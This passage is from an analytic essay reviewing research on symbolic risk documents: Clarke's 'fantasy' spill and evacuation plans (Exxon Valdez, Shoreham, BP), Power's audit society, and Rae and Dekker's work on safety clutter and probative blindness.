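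The larger spill scenario was the least believable part of Alyeska's plan, and it was there because state regulators had demanded more caution. Alyeska had not wanted to include it. Its planners called a spill of this size "highly unlikely" and gave it two pages of detail. They estimated that the most likely spill during the terminal's thirty-year life would be 1,000 barrels.

### What happened in Prince William Sound

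The tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989 and eventually spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. A state official boarded the ship and telephoned Alyeska's president, as the plan required. Clarke repeats an allegation that the president found the news too hard to believe and went back to sleep.

Alyeska had planned to get booms, the floating barriers that hold oil in place, to a large spill within five hours. But the only barge that could carry them was due for replacement, and workers had unloaded its 7,000 feet of boom. Reloading delayed the barge by ten hours. Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive, and another 21 hours passed before anyone put a boom around the ship. On the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour kept boats and aircraft away. Within two weeks, oil had reached almost 1,100 miles of shoreline.

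Many people in Alaska thought that the plan was sound but the organizations had carried it out badly. The sea was calm for the first two days, so they believed a faster crew could have contained the oil. Clarke doubts that any amount of boom could have held so large a slick, and he points to the supply of dispersants, the chemicals that break oil into fine particles. Alyeska needed nearly 500,000 gallons and had 4,000. The calm sea fits either explanation, but the shortage is hard to blame on slow crews, because anyone could have compared the stock with the need before the accident.

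Events at Sawmill Bay, an important salmon hatchery, support both sides. In its smaller scenario, Alyeska had promised to protect the bay with booms within six hours, but no major organization did so for several days after the grounding. Fishers from Cordova and other villages asked Exxon for help and then asked the state. When neither acted, they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. A determined group could evidently protect at least one bay. Clarke blames the delay partly on too much organization. At least five contingency plans covered the sound, with instructions for more than a dozen organizations, and he thinks officials could not move quickly within them. He admits that a strong version of this argument would overstate the case.

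### Shoreham and nuclear war

The Shoreham evacuation plan was never used in a reactor accident. The Long Island Lighting Company built a nuclear power station at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York, but could not run it without an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The county concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part. The company therefore wrote a plan in which its own employees would do much of the work, including directing traffic.

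In Guillén's summary, moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if they cooperate and nobody panics, and emergency workers may leave their posts to look after their families. The comparison with storms fails on this second problem, because an electrician who repairs cables after a hurricane has usually had time to make sure that his children are safe, while one who directs traffic near a leaking reactor has not.

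The plan failed to persuade Suffolk County and its residents, the people it most needed to persuade. The county had its own experts, and the residents knew the roads. Federal regulators licensed the plant in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close it, and it never operated commercially. So fantasy documents do not always win legitimacy, particularly when the audience can check the claims against its own experience.

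Clarke wrote about Shoreham in 1996 with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who was not a neutral observer. *Charles Perrow CV* lists consulting and testimony in 1986 to help the county legislature oppose the plant. That does not make their account wrong, and the traffic problem is real, but the company would presumably have told the story differently.

American planning for nuclear war offers a purer case, because nobody had experienced a full nuclear exchange. Guillén recounts the US Postal Service's plan, which set out who would give orders, who would replace the dead and what transport would be available. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be able to write letters or pay bills, let alone read the letters or deposit the payments. The planners had kept measures that make sense in an ordinary emergency, such as a list of deputies after a fire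 at a sorting office, and assumed that the rest of the country would still be intact.

### BP's plan as a later test

*Mission Improbable* appeared eleven years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, so BP's spill plan gives some idea of how well Clarke's argument applies to a case he had not seen. In his 2010 essay, written while oil was still flowing, he predicted that the response would fail. He thought it highly likely that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water. If so, he wrote, the industry had never modelled anything close to a worst case.

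That last guess was wrong, at least about the rate of flow. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) reports that BP planned for a blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day from an exploratory well. The actual well released about a quarter of that or less, between 53,000 and 62,000 barrels a day, or about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, according to *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* from BOEM, the federal offshore energy bureau. Environmental Defense Fund (2010) found a much smaller worst case in the same appendix, 177,400 barrels in total for sites more than ten miles offshore, but that figure may refer to a different kind of facility.

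BP's planners misjudged what the company could do about a blowout. They claimed its skimmers could recover 491,721 barrels a day, a figure they had already reduced from the equipment's rated capacity. According to Legal Planet, skimmers had collected only 67,143 barrels by 6 July, after eleven weeks, an amount that would have taken a little over three hours at the claimed rate. Elsewhere in the plan, the planners gave the daily capacity as 339,207 barrels. They also listed total storage for less than 300,000 barrels, which the skimmers would have filled in about fifteen hours at the higher rate.

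Crews had also burned 238,095 barrels by that date. Together, skimming and burning had removed about 6 per cent of the oil that the well eventually released. BP captured more oil at the well, before it reached open water, but Clarke's 20 per cent standard doesn't really cover that. His prediction about recovery at sea therefore looks right, though it was a fairly safe one to make with the well already out of control.

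Parts of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) were operational. It opens with a practical guide for the person in charge, including a method for estimating the size of a slick from its colour. A silvery film means about 50 gallons per square mile and a dark one about 1,332. People have worked with ordinary slicks for a long time, so there is no reason to doubt this advice. The planners also told staff to round off their estimates so that nobody would mistake them for precise ones, although the figure of 491,721 barrels is not rounded. Because one document can mix operational and fantasy planning, it is better to ask whether experience supports each claim than to call the whole document a fantasy.

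### Why regulators sign and authors believe

Clarke thinks greed explains only part of why companies make bad plans. Realistic planning costs money, and no oil company would have gone to Alaska without the prospect of large profits. But the state's environmental regulators approved Alyeska's plan and had not developed one of their own. The Coast Guard had reduced its ability to track ships near Valdez. The head of the state agency later said that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry". The state also drew 85 per cent of its budget from oil, which probably discouraged officials from challenging the industry.

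Regulators may have too few people to ask them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill* reports that the Interior Department had 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf when BP's well blew out. But a lack of staff cannot be the whole reason, because someone reading a plan can notice, without visiting a rig, that it gives two different figures for the same skimmers.

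A regulator with plenty of staff would still face a difficult choice. Clarke writes that a true worst case in Prince William Sound would leave responders unable to do anything. An honest plan would have to admit this, and the official who received it would then have to stop the tankers or say publicly that the state accepted the risk. In his 2010 essay, Clarke argues that politicians and regulators avoid discussing this openly. Approving a reassuring plan lets them put the discussion off. Current American rules leave some room for honesty. *Worst Case Discharge Scenarios for Oil and Gas Offshore Facilities*, from the federal offshore safety regulator BSEE, explains that operators must identify what they need to respond "to the maximum extent practicable". An operator could presumably meet that requirement while admitting that very little is practicable.

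People can write such plans without lying. Clarke calls the oil companies' and governments' concern for safety a charade, but adds that they "may well believe in it". He attributes the belief to a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of thought that filters out bad news and highlights good news. In Alaska the good news was twelve years without a catastrophic spill. But oil executives had told Congress before the pipeline opened that accidents were bound to happen, and experts expected at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons somewhere every year. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the Exxon Valdez, he still said it was impossible, because "we have the perfect system".

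This differs from structural secrecy because much of the bad news in Alaska was available to everyone, and people set it aside. It also differs from the simplest form of decoupling, because a company with no real practice for handling huge spills has nothing to keep separate from its plan.

Clarke's evidence shows that the vice-admiral plainly believed a disaster would not happen, but it is much less clear that anyone believed the clean-up would work if one did. Alyeska had resisted writing the larger scenario, and Clarke reads its opening disclaimer as a sign that the company had little faith in the rest of it. People who are sure they will never need a plan have little reason to form an opinion about its numbers, and this may describe the plan's writers better than sincere belief or deceit does.

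### Whether Clarke chose plans that failed

A study that looks only at failed plans can't show how often plans succeed. Clarke acknowledges in his Exxon report that he concentrated on failure, because people usually learn more from criticism than from praise. He adds that organizations are generally better at predicting the future than most others who try.

The objection applies to the Exxon Valdez, but not to Shoreham or the Postal Service, since the disasters they planned for never happened. Clarke judged those plans by their assumptions. This avoids choosing cases by their outcome, but it leaves unknown how the plans would have performed. Other oil companies in the Gulf had not had a blowout in 2010, yet their plans closely resembled BP's, so whatever produced BP's plan was evidently not unique to BP.

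Clarke's dozen or so case studies are not a proper test, which would collect plans before any accident, sort them by how much experience supported them, and then compare the responses. Guillén notes that Clarke discusses several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so he hasn't defined planning as useless. But cases picked for their interest cannot show how common fantasy documents are.

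A bad outcome is also weak evidence against a plan. In *Contingency planning for crisis management*, Eriksson and McConnell argue that good planning does not guarantee a good response and that poor planning does not always lead to a bad one, because planners can anticipate only some of what happens in a crisis. They warn against condemning planners too quickly. Clarke's criticism of Alyeska mostly still holds, because it relies on things people could have checked beforehand, such as the fair weather in both scenarios. It would be much weaker if it relied on events during the response, such as the president's going back to sleep.

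### Whether a symbolic plan can still be useful

Guillén mainly criticizes Clarke for never deciding whether fantasy documents do nothing or do harm. In some places Clarke suggests that organizations write them and carry on as before. Towards the end of the book, he argues that they make organizations less vigilant and less likely to learn, and that people may neglect prevention if they think a good plan will deal with any failure. Guillén suspects the second view is correct but wanted clearer support for it. The difference matters because a harmful document leaves people less safe than they would be with no plan, rather than just wasting the time it took to write.

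Alyeska's spill plan in Alaska may have done harm by making managers complacent. The company once had a group whose only task was to prepare for spills and respond to them, but in the early 1980s it gave the responders other primary duties. Clarke attributes the change to growing confidence in the safety of the whole system, which several quiet years could have produced without any plan. He writes in his 2010 essay that fantasy plans cannot guide emergency workers, but that would be true whether or not such plans also make managers complacent.

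He makes a better case for a different harm, the loss of legitimacy. In the Exxon report he argues that the public trusts organizations less once it sees that they claimed more control than they had. On this argument, a fantasy document gains trust now at the expense of trust later, although a company that never has a major accident may never lose that trust.

*Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) extends Clarke's idea to the reports that governments and agencies issue after a disaster. Birkland argues that many of these "lessons learned" reports have little to do with the disaster's real causes, and that their authors mainly want to prove that somebody in authority has done something. It is hard to test whether anyone has learned from an extreme event, for much the same reason that it is hard to test a plan for one.

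Even so, a plan that cannot deliver what it promises may contain useful parts. Clarke calls some sections of the Alaskan plans fine models of preparation. For example, they listed the people officials should call, and on the night of the grounding an official called the right person.

Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, start from the fact that most organizations have to have plans. They accept that plans comfort the public, policy makers and the organizations themselves, and expect plans to survive for that reason. They suggest that, since organizations spend so much on plans, the plans might as well be realistic, and should include guidance for when the organization itself partly or completely fails. Such a plan for Prince William Sound might have assumed that the barge would be out of service and listed which hatcheries crews should protect first with whatever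 boom they could find.

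## Michael Power: audits that check the system of control instead of the work

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, studied paperwork about ordinary work such as teaching, medicine and bookkeeping. An outsider could in principle observe this work, whereas the planners Clarke studied wrote about disasters that nobody had ever managed. Power argued that auditors seldom observe the work and instead examine the organization's own arrangements for checking itself, and that organizations then restructure themselves to give auditors something to examine.

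### How auditing spread

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power asked why Britain and other countries had added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to financial ones. His answer is mainly political. From the early 1980s, British governments gave the managers of public services more independence but still wanted central control, and audits seemed to allow both. A minister who no longer decided how a hospital spent its budget could still make the hospital account for it. Accounting firms were happy to sell the new services, and transparency is hard to oppose in public. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, auditing had become a rationalized myth, and an institution that refused to be audited would seem to have something to hide.

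The new auditors could rarely judge the work directly. Accountants, for example, can't tell whether a surgeon operated well, but they know how to check a system of control. A large company records too many transactions for anyone to check them all, so a financial auditor first assesses its internal controls, such as a rule that one person orders goods and another approves the payment, and then decides how many individual entries to test.

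This is sensible as long as somebody still tests the entries. In a 1994 essay, Power described a purer form, the systems audit. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a critical reading of that essay, quotes his description of auditors who inspect "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" and not its daily practice. The outside firm that checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its policy's main procedures does something similar. Safety audits can also miss serious hazards when they check the system instead of the practice.

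Organizations respond by making themselves auditable. An experienced teacher may know which of her pupils are struggling, but an auditor can't use this knowledge until the teacher records it in the same format her colleagues use. So the school introduces a form, asks someone to collect the forms and sets up a committee to review them. The school can now pass an audit, but its pupils will learn more only if the forms reveal something the teachers had missed, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether they do.

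Regulators can strengthen the incentive. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) observed that some regulators inspected firms less if the firms' control systems seemed effective. His main example was Britain's Financial Services Authority. This policy gives inspectors more time for firms that look dangerous, but it also rewards firms for making their controls look better.

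### Decoupling and colonization

Power thinks audits can fail in two opposite ways. The organization can keep the audit away from the work (decoupling), or the demands of audit can reshape the work (colonization).

Suppose auditors judge social work teams by the share of case files that contain a completed assessment form. One team decouples the audit from its work by hiring a clerk to fill in the forms from the social workers' notes. Its files pass every audit, and the social workers visit families as they did before, well or badly. In another team, the social workers fill in the forms themselves, and the audit colonizes their work. With two hours left on a Friday, one of them can visit a family she is worried about or finish four forms, and she finishes the forms. After a few years, her manager considers her one of the best people on the team because her files are always complete, and she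 has begun to think so too.

A determined inspector could discover the clerk but would find nothing wrong in the other team, whose forms may be accurate. Colonization probably also does more harm, since the clerk costs only a salary. Power (1999) argues that audits often have unintended effects like these because they impose their own values on the organizations they examine.

Colonization overlaps with means-ends decoupling, in which people carry out a policy that does little for its purpose. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) describes the audit society as means-ends decoupling on a very large scale. Colonization goes further in one respect, because people give up useful work to satisfy the audit, whereas a technician who carefully reads the wrong gauges loses only the time it takes.

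Power's real examples are less clear-cut than the one about social workers. He mentions diversity officers who can offer only half a day of awareness training a year, so attendance certificates may be the company's only evidence of compliance. This looks like decoupling, because managers can go on hiring as before. His example of colonization comes from research on American law schools by the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland. Deans thought that published rankings undermined their schools' values, yet they focused more and more on the figures used in the rankings, such as how many graduates found jobs. However, a ranking is not an audit in the usual sense, and critics have complained that Power uses the word "audit" too loosely.

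### Why a failed audit leads to more auditing

Power thinks that when audits miss what matters, people usually ask for more auditing rather than lose faith in it, partly because it is hard to establish that an audit has failed. Investors expect an audit to catch fraud or warn of a collapse, but auditors promise much less. When a company collapses soon after a clean report, its auditor can say that the managers hid the evidence, and critics can reply that the auditor was careless or too friendly with the client. Both explanations are consistent with the method being sound, and both suggest that stricter auditing would help.

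According to Maltby, the 1994 essay also gives a more cynical explanation. The gap between what the public expects and what an audit provides benefits auditors, who can charge for the higher level of assurance, and regulators, who can appear to supply it.

In his 2004 lecture, Power described the same habit of responding to disasters with more formal control. After the family doctor Harold Shipman murdered many of his patients, attention in Britain turned to systems for registering and monitoring doctors. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required directors to evaluate their companies' controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on whether those controls worked.

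These examples don't show that the extra control was useless. A system that compared deaths among different doctors' patients might have stopped Shipman years earlier. Power argues that people tend to choose this remedy whether or not it would have prevented the last failure, and a short list of disasters can't test that claim. The American law also required more of auditors than a ritual would. They now had to give an opinion on whether controls were effective, which they had been reluctant to do publicly, and had tended to report on management's procedures instead. Power repeats a report that the American financial regulator expected auditors to state some objection in a fifth of the new opinions, and audits that found fault that often would be hard to dismiss as ceremony.

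### Experts who manage the risk to themselves

The lecture is mainly about how fear of blame affects experts. Power distinguishes primary risks, such as the risk that a company's accounts are badly wrong, from secondary risks, such as the risk that its auditor will lose money or reputation over them. He argues that the professions and public bodies that manage primary risks for everyone else were devoting more and more of their effort to secondary ones.

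Power traces the interest in managing reputation to 1995, when Shell tried to dispose of an old oil installation, the Brent Spar, at sea. Shell had calculated that this would do the least environmental harm but hadn't explained its reasoning to the public, and drivers boycotted its filling stations, particularly in Germany. Later, when Enron's auditor, Andersen, collapsed, accountants concluded that a few employees could bring down a whole firm. Accountants traditionally ignore errors too small to matter, but even a small fine can badly damage a reputation. If almost any problem can do such damage, managers have a reason to keep records of nearly everything.

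The resulting documents are often uninformative. Power says university teachers had begun to write blander references for students, so employers hired consultants to find out what the references left out. He reports predictions that lawyers and accountants would send the authorities many reports of possible money laundering, mainly to protect themselves. He also expected auditors' reports to become standardised and defensive. People who write this way can be honest and accurate and still withhold the judgement the reader wanted. Clarke's planners promised more than anyone could deliver, but Power's experts commit themselves to as little as they can, so a risk document with little content deserves as much suspicion as one full of promises.

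Power doesn't blame the experts, because each acts sensibly given what happens to people whose judgement turns out to be wrong, and none of them can safely stop first. He considers the objection that damage to reputation is a primary risk for a company whose main asset is its name. He accepts that such a company should protect its name, but points out that the people inside it still have reason to avoid personal blame. He gives less attention to the simpler objection that an airline worried about its reputation has a strong reason to prevent crashes.

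His remedy is for organizations to experiment more and for the public to accept that a reasonable judgement may turn out to be wrong. He admits this may sound idealistic.

The evidence in the lecture is fairly thin. Power noticed the growth of interest in risk while looking through twenty years of two accountancy magazines before throwing them away, and he calls these observations impressionistic. He develops the argument at book length in *Organized Uncertainty* (Power, 2008). Risk management creates demands for proof that people acted, and these demands create new risks to reputation. For example, once everyone expects a form, a missing form can become a scandal even if nothing else went wrong.

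### How an audit trail changes the people who produce it

Fear of blame explains why people keep defensive records, but not why some people who dislike audits come to welcome them. Power's 2019 theoretical article proposes a model of how this happens, with one extended illustration and no original data.

In accounting, an audit trail is the set of records that lets someone follow a transaction from the original receipt to the published accounts, or back again. In Power's account, staff first produce "primary traces", simple records in a standard form, such as a tick on a checklist or a score on a questionnaire. The organization then combines many traces into a "performance account", such as an annual report, which outsiders may use to rank it against others. The traces have to leave out most of what happened, because detailed and varied records are hard to add together.

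Producing the traces gradually changes the people who do it. Power describes a conflict between "push" and "pull". Push is their resistance to records that seem crude and at odds with what they value. Pull is the attraction of seeing their performance recorded as a fact that others recognize. Push is stronger at first. As record-keeping becomes routine, it takes up more of people's attention, resisting it becomes tiring or risky, and the records start to feel like descriptions of reality, a quality Power calls "facticity". He says it has little to do with whether the records are accurate.

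Power illustrates the model with a story he calls "not entirely fictional" about a university researcher. A chief executive emails her to say that her research helped him improve how his company is managed. She is proud of the email but does nothing with it. Later, her university has to report on the impact of its research outside academia.

In the first stage of the model, her dean strongly encourages her to write a case study with the email as evidence. She complies but thinks the exercise is crude, because research benefits society in indirect ways that no case study can capture. In the second stage, a newly appointed "chief impact officer" helps her with the case study, and outside assessors give it the highest score. The dean, who says he shares her doubts, congratulates her and receives a bonus. Colleagues begin to treat her as an expert on impact. By the third stage, she seeks out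 such emails, edits them for possible inspectors and advises other researchers to do the same, all without being made to. The first email was a by-product of useful research, but she now spends some of her time obtaining more.

The story makes colonization easier to understand, because every step is pleasant or at least reasonable. It also contradicts Meyer and Rowan, who expected organizations to avoid inspection. Both accounts could be right about different periods, if staff first keep a new audit at a distance and later absorb it. Decoupling should then become less common the longer an organization has been subject to a particular audit. Researchers could test this by following the same organizations for several years.

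Power expects the speed of the change to depend on four conditions:

- **Fit with existing work.** Pilots accept checklists because pilots usually design them and need them to fly. A bank that has to prove it has a good "culture" is likely to meet more resistance.
- **Habits outside work.** People who rate restaurants and track their own health should object less to ratings at work.
- **Fear of blame.** After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies and their advisers documented internal controls in far more detail than the law required.
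- **The power of specialist staff.** Risk managers and compliance officers gain influence by building reporting systems, so strong departments spread audit trails faster. Diversity officers often lack that influence.

Power admits that the model simplifies. Its strongest version implies that people would lose their critical judgement entirely, which he thinks is unlikely. He also says little about how colleagues influence one another.

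### When auditing adds value

In the 2019 article, Power also concedes, perhaps surprisingly given his earlier work, that auditing is not inherently harmful and can help an organization take a value seriously. A company may sincerely believe in sustainability, but the belief has little effect until somebody turns it into routines and records. Following the sociologist Philip Selznick, Power argues that this step always puts the value at risk because people may start to serve the record instead, but without this step they may forget the value.

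The pilot's checklist is the clearest case of a record that does some good, since ticking each item helps the pilot prepare the aircraft and also leaves a trace for an auditor. Student satisfaction scores are a more doubtful case, because they may distort teaching, but they also make it harder for a school to ignore its students. Power also credits Sarbanes-Oxley with eventually making the value of internal controls visible to the public, although companies at first treated it as a box-ticking exercise. He does not claim that it reduced fraud, and making a control more visible does not necessarily make it more effective.

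### Whether there is an audit society

Josephine Maltby of the University of York doubts that Power established his main claim. Her paper is mostly about the 1994 essay, so not every criticism applies to the book. The paper is very sarcastic, but several of its points are good.

Maltby objects first to Power's refusal to define an audit. Power wrote that how people use the idea of an audit matters more than what different audits "really" are. Maltby replies that this lets him count anything called an audit as evidence. Her examples are a personal trainer's audit of his clients' muscles and a Scottish school project in which children audit their snacks. The examples are silly, but anyone who claims that auditing has exploded needs to say what counts as an audit.

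Maltby also thinks Power's history of auditing starts too late. Power treats the audit of company accounts as the model that later spread to government, but English royal officials were auditing accounts in the twelfth century. Auditing did not always express distrust between owners and managers, either. In the cotton companies of nineteenth-century Oldham, small shareholders acted as amateur auditors, and the local newspapers published the accounts. Maltby adds that even an audit paid for by the company can find real dangers. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal hazards to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam. This counts against any claim that audits cannot check the work itself, though one good audit is little evidence of how common such audits are.

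Her most damaging criticism concerns evidence. She cites a study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004), which found no dramatic growth in audit's role and even some decline. Hood and colleagues called Power's thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by their outcome, as Clarke did with the Exxon Valdez. Power had made the problem worse in 2003 by urging researchers to concentrate on evidence of auditing's negative consequences, while conceding that the existing evidence was limited.

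Maltby ends by suggesting that complaints about auditing come from educated professionals who resent being held accountable. Some may, but a doctor who resents an audit can still be right that it wastes her time.

Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, are friendlier. They question Power's explanation for the growth of auditing, his definition of audit, what he means by auditability and how he relates audit to performance measurement. They also think auditing could play a more positive role in society than he generally allows. Power largely accepts this point in his 2019 article.

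Power responded to the early debate in "The Audit Society: Second Thoughts", published in the same journal in 2000, and has kept revising the thesis since. In the self-critical *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) asks whether the thesis needs to change now that digital technology has blurred the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) offers the audit trail model as his answer to three weaknesses that critics had identified: too much attention to Britain, selection on the dependent variable, and no explanation of how the effects of auditing persist.

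The model is a good answer to only the last of these. It describes a plausible way that people come to want more auditing, but a theoretical model can't show how often this happens or whether it happens outside Britain. Power says its propositions are testable, but also that a single counterexample would not necessarily undermine the general logic. That is reasonable if the model describes a tendency, but he doesn't say how many counterexamples would undermine it.

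Power's account of colonization does not depend on the claim that auditing has exploded. If auditors examine an organization's control system, its staff have a reason to adapt to the examination, whether the country has more or fewer auditors than in 1980. Testing the claim of an explosion requires a measure, and the 2019 article suggests using the share of all working time that people spend representing, reporting and evaluating performance.

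## Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker: safety work that does not make operations safer

The auditors Power described mostly examined offices, schools and hospitals. Researchers who study accidents found a similar growth of checking and recording on building sites and oil rigs, where the records are meant to prevent deaths. Several of these researchers worked together at Griffith University in Australia, including Sidney Dekker, a psychologist by training, and Drew Rae, who studies safety practices by watching people at work.

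### The bureaucratization of safety

In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), Dekker argued that since the 1970s companies have increasingly managed safety through specialists, formal rules and records. He accepts that this has reduced harm, but thinks it now has side effects that work against its purpose. Dekker's *Employees* (2014), an article for safety professionals, defines bureaucratization as administrative control, by people who may not represent those doing the work, over how an organization's safety effort relates to its aims.

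Dekker cites one count in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008, while the number of regulations interpreting them grew a hundredfold. Across 116 countries, the number of companies with a health and safety certificate rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009. Regulators had begun to let companies manage their own safety, but wanted data to prove that they were doing so. Companies that contracted work out wanted the same proof from their contractors, and computers made the data easy to collect.

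Some of the results are absurd. An Australian wildlife surveyor described having to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with safety glasses, steel-capped boots and long sleeves buttoned at the wrist. Dekker points out that the clothing could bring on heat stroke sooner in that climate. A more serious example is BP, which warned in 2008, two years before its well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, that it had "too many risk processes" and could no longer manage them effectively.

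Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, reviewed research on why injury rates in many industries have stopped falling and why companies with excellent safety records still have disasters. They cite data from Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, where lower rates of reported incidents went with higher rates of death (a correlation of −0.82). If that holds elsewhere, a fall in reported injuries may reflect less reporting rather than safer work. But the correlation could also reflect changes in the economy or in building methods over those fifteen years, so it does not show that suppressed reports caused the deaths.

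They also cite a panel of construction experts who rated written safety policies, record-keeping and emergency planning among the least effective precautions, and support from senior managers among the most effective. The ratings are opinions rather than injury counts, but the experts had no obvious reason to underrate paperwork.

Dekker and Pitzer apply Clarke's term "fantasy documents" to many audits, safety cases and probability calculations. This stretches the term, since Clarke meant plans for disasters that nobody had managed before, and many people have experience of work such as scaffolding. Dekker and Pitzer object instead that a document fixes one picture of work that keeps changing, so it soon stops matching how anyone works.

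### Safety clutter

In 2018, Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Dekker called part of this problem "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer. The definition depends on effect, so an activity can be clutter even if the law requires it and everyone performs it sincerely.

The researchers came across safety clutter without setting out to study it. In *How to reduce safety clutter*, an interview for Safety Labs by Slice, Rae explains that they had spent weeks or months at a time inside various organizations, watching ordinary work. They pooled what they had seen, looked for patterns, and then asked safety practitioners which of their tentative conclusions they would dispute. This method is well suited to discovering that clutter exists, but it can't reliably show how common it is.

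The paper identifies three mechanisms that produce clutter:

- **Duplication.** To get onto one site, a subcontractor's worker had to sit through five inductions, the safety briefings for newcomers. The client and the contractor each had a general one and one for the project, and the site had its own. Everyone involved had auditors to satisfy, so nobody could rely on anybody else's briefing.
- **Generalization.** Office cleaners had to take training for heavy equipment because their office stood on a high-hazard site, where a rule required it of everyone. Exempting them might have meant another form to prove that they never entered the dangerous area.
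- **Over-specification.** A daily vehicle check required drivers to confirm that the fuel cap was on, including drivers of electric cars. People add such steps one at a time, usually after something has gone wrong, and then apply the longer procedure to jobs it doesn't fit.

Simplifying safety rules can make matters worse. Companies sometimes reduce their rules to ten essential ones, of which perhaps three matter on a given site. Rae tells of a manager who had to confirm that a site followed all ten. One rule covered working at height, which nobody there was doing, so he asked someone to put up a ladder to let him tick the box for that rule.

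Clutter accumulates because activities are easier to add than to remove. Rae became interested in the subject when a general manager for safety complained to him about "Take 5s", short written risk checks that workers complete before a task. The manager could have introduced the checks the next morning without any evidence that they worked, but he would have needed the board's approval and evidence that they didn't work to abolish them. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that none of the organizations in the study demanded evidence before adding an activity.

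Companies also have more occasions to add safety work than to remove it. Accident investigators and auditors recommend new precautions and almost never tell a company to do less. Rae knows of one exception, the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash, which listed the accumulation of railway rules among the causes.

Rae doubts the common claim by companies that they need the paperwork for legal protection. A company that spends $100,000 to avoid a possible $50,000 fine has made a bad investment, and a court will think worse of a company if its forms turn out to be a token effort. He suspects that people mainly want protection from criticism and from their own doubts, which is close to Power's view of experts who manage the risk to themselves. Regulators have also told Rae that they never wanted some documents that companies said regulators demanded.

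The 2018 paper proposes three tests for recognizing clutter. *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to a podcast episode with Rae, lists them as contribution, confidence and consensus. Contribution is whether the activity makes operations safer, confidence is how sure people are of the answer, and consensus is how far people in different positions agree on it. Five identical inductions do badly on all three, since hardly anyone would defend the fifth. A Take 5 is harder to judge because, according to Rae, some people strongly believe in the checks and others resent them.

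Safety clutter takes time, makes workers cynical about safety in general, and makes it difficult to change how the work is done. In extreme cases, supervisors leave the shop floor at midday to spend the afternoon on the next day's paperwork. But Rae says that he and his colleagues have the least evidence about these harms. They know that clutter annoys people, but proving that it injures anyone would be difficult and possibly unethical.

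The paper also recommended controlled trials, so that a company that dropped an activity could show critics the evidence for doing so. Rae has since changed his mind about this. His group ran trials which, he believes, showed quite conclusively that certain activities did not work as people supposed and did some harm. The companies had gone to considerable trouble to support the trials, but they kept the activities anyway. This is stronger evidence for the asymmetry than any of the original examples, because these companies already had evidence against the activities they kept.

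### Safety work and the safety of work

In 2019 Rae and Provan drew a more general distinction between safety work, which is everything an organization does to manage and demonstrate safety, and the safety of work, which is whether people avoid harm while doing their jobs. A guard on a saw contributes to both. A quarterly safety newsletter is safety work, but it may or may not improve the safety of work, and few companies ask whether it does.

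Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety is what people say and do to show that they care about safety. Demonstrated safety is work done to satisfy outsiders. Administrative safety maintains the safety system itself. Physical safety changes the equipment or the task, and is the only kind that alters the hazard directly. The other kinds may still help, but only by leading somebody to act, for example if a director's speech persuades an electrician to report a fault.

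The safety of work can also come from arrangements that nobody thinks of as safety. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) spent three months studying an organization that repairs water mains and sewers. Companies write policies and procedures to encourage workers to stop dangerous jobs. The crews in this study stopped jobs often, usually by handing them to another crew. A plumber working alone might pass a deep burst main to a pair with an excavator and describe this as finding the best way to finish the job.

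The checklists sometimes led crews to consider stopping, but they seldom did stop. If one crew could not comply with a rule at a site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing over the job would not have made anyone safer. Buying another excavator would have done more to get jobs stopped than rewriting the checklist. The researchers rode with only six of these crews, which included ten operators, so other workplaces may differ.

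This gap resembles means-ends decoupling, but Rae and Provan's distinction is broader, because it also covers the useful work that no policy describes.

### Probative blindness

In 2017, Rae and the computer scientist Rob Alexander used the idea of probative blindness to explain why intelligent people go on trusting safety activities that contribute nothing. A safety activity is probatively blind if it raises people's confidence even though it could not have revealed a problem.

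Suppose a chemical plant has 100 gas detectors, and the sensors in ten of them have failed. Once a month a technician presses the test button on each detector, sees a lamp light up, and ticks a sheet. The button tests only the lamp's circuit, not the sensor, so the ten failed detectors pass too.

| | Button test | Test with real gas |
|---|---|---|
| Working detectors that pass | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
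| Dead detectors that pass | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Chance that a detector which passed works | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | 90 ÷ 92 = 98% |

A manager who knew the failure rate should put the chance that a given detector works at 90 per cent both before and after the button test. But after the test he has a sheet with 100 ticks on it, and he will probably feel much more confident. A test with real gas that catches eight of the ten dead sensors would justify some of that confidence, although two bad detectors would remain.

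A test result is evidence of safety only to the extent that it is more likely if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. A result that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's mind, however careful the test or long the report.

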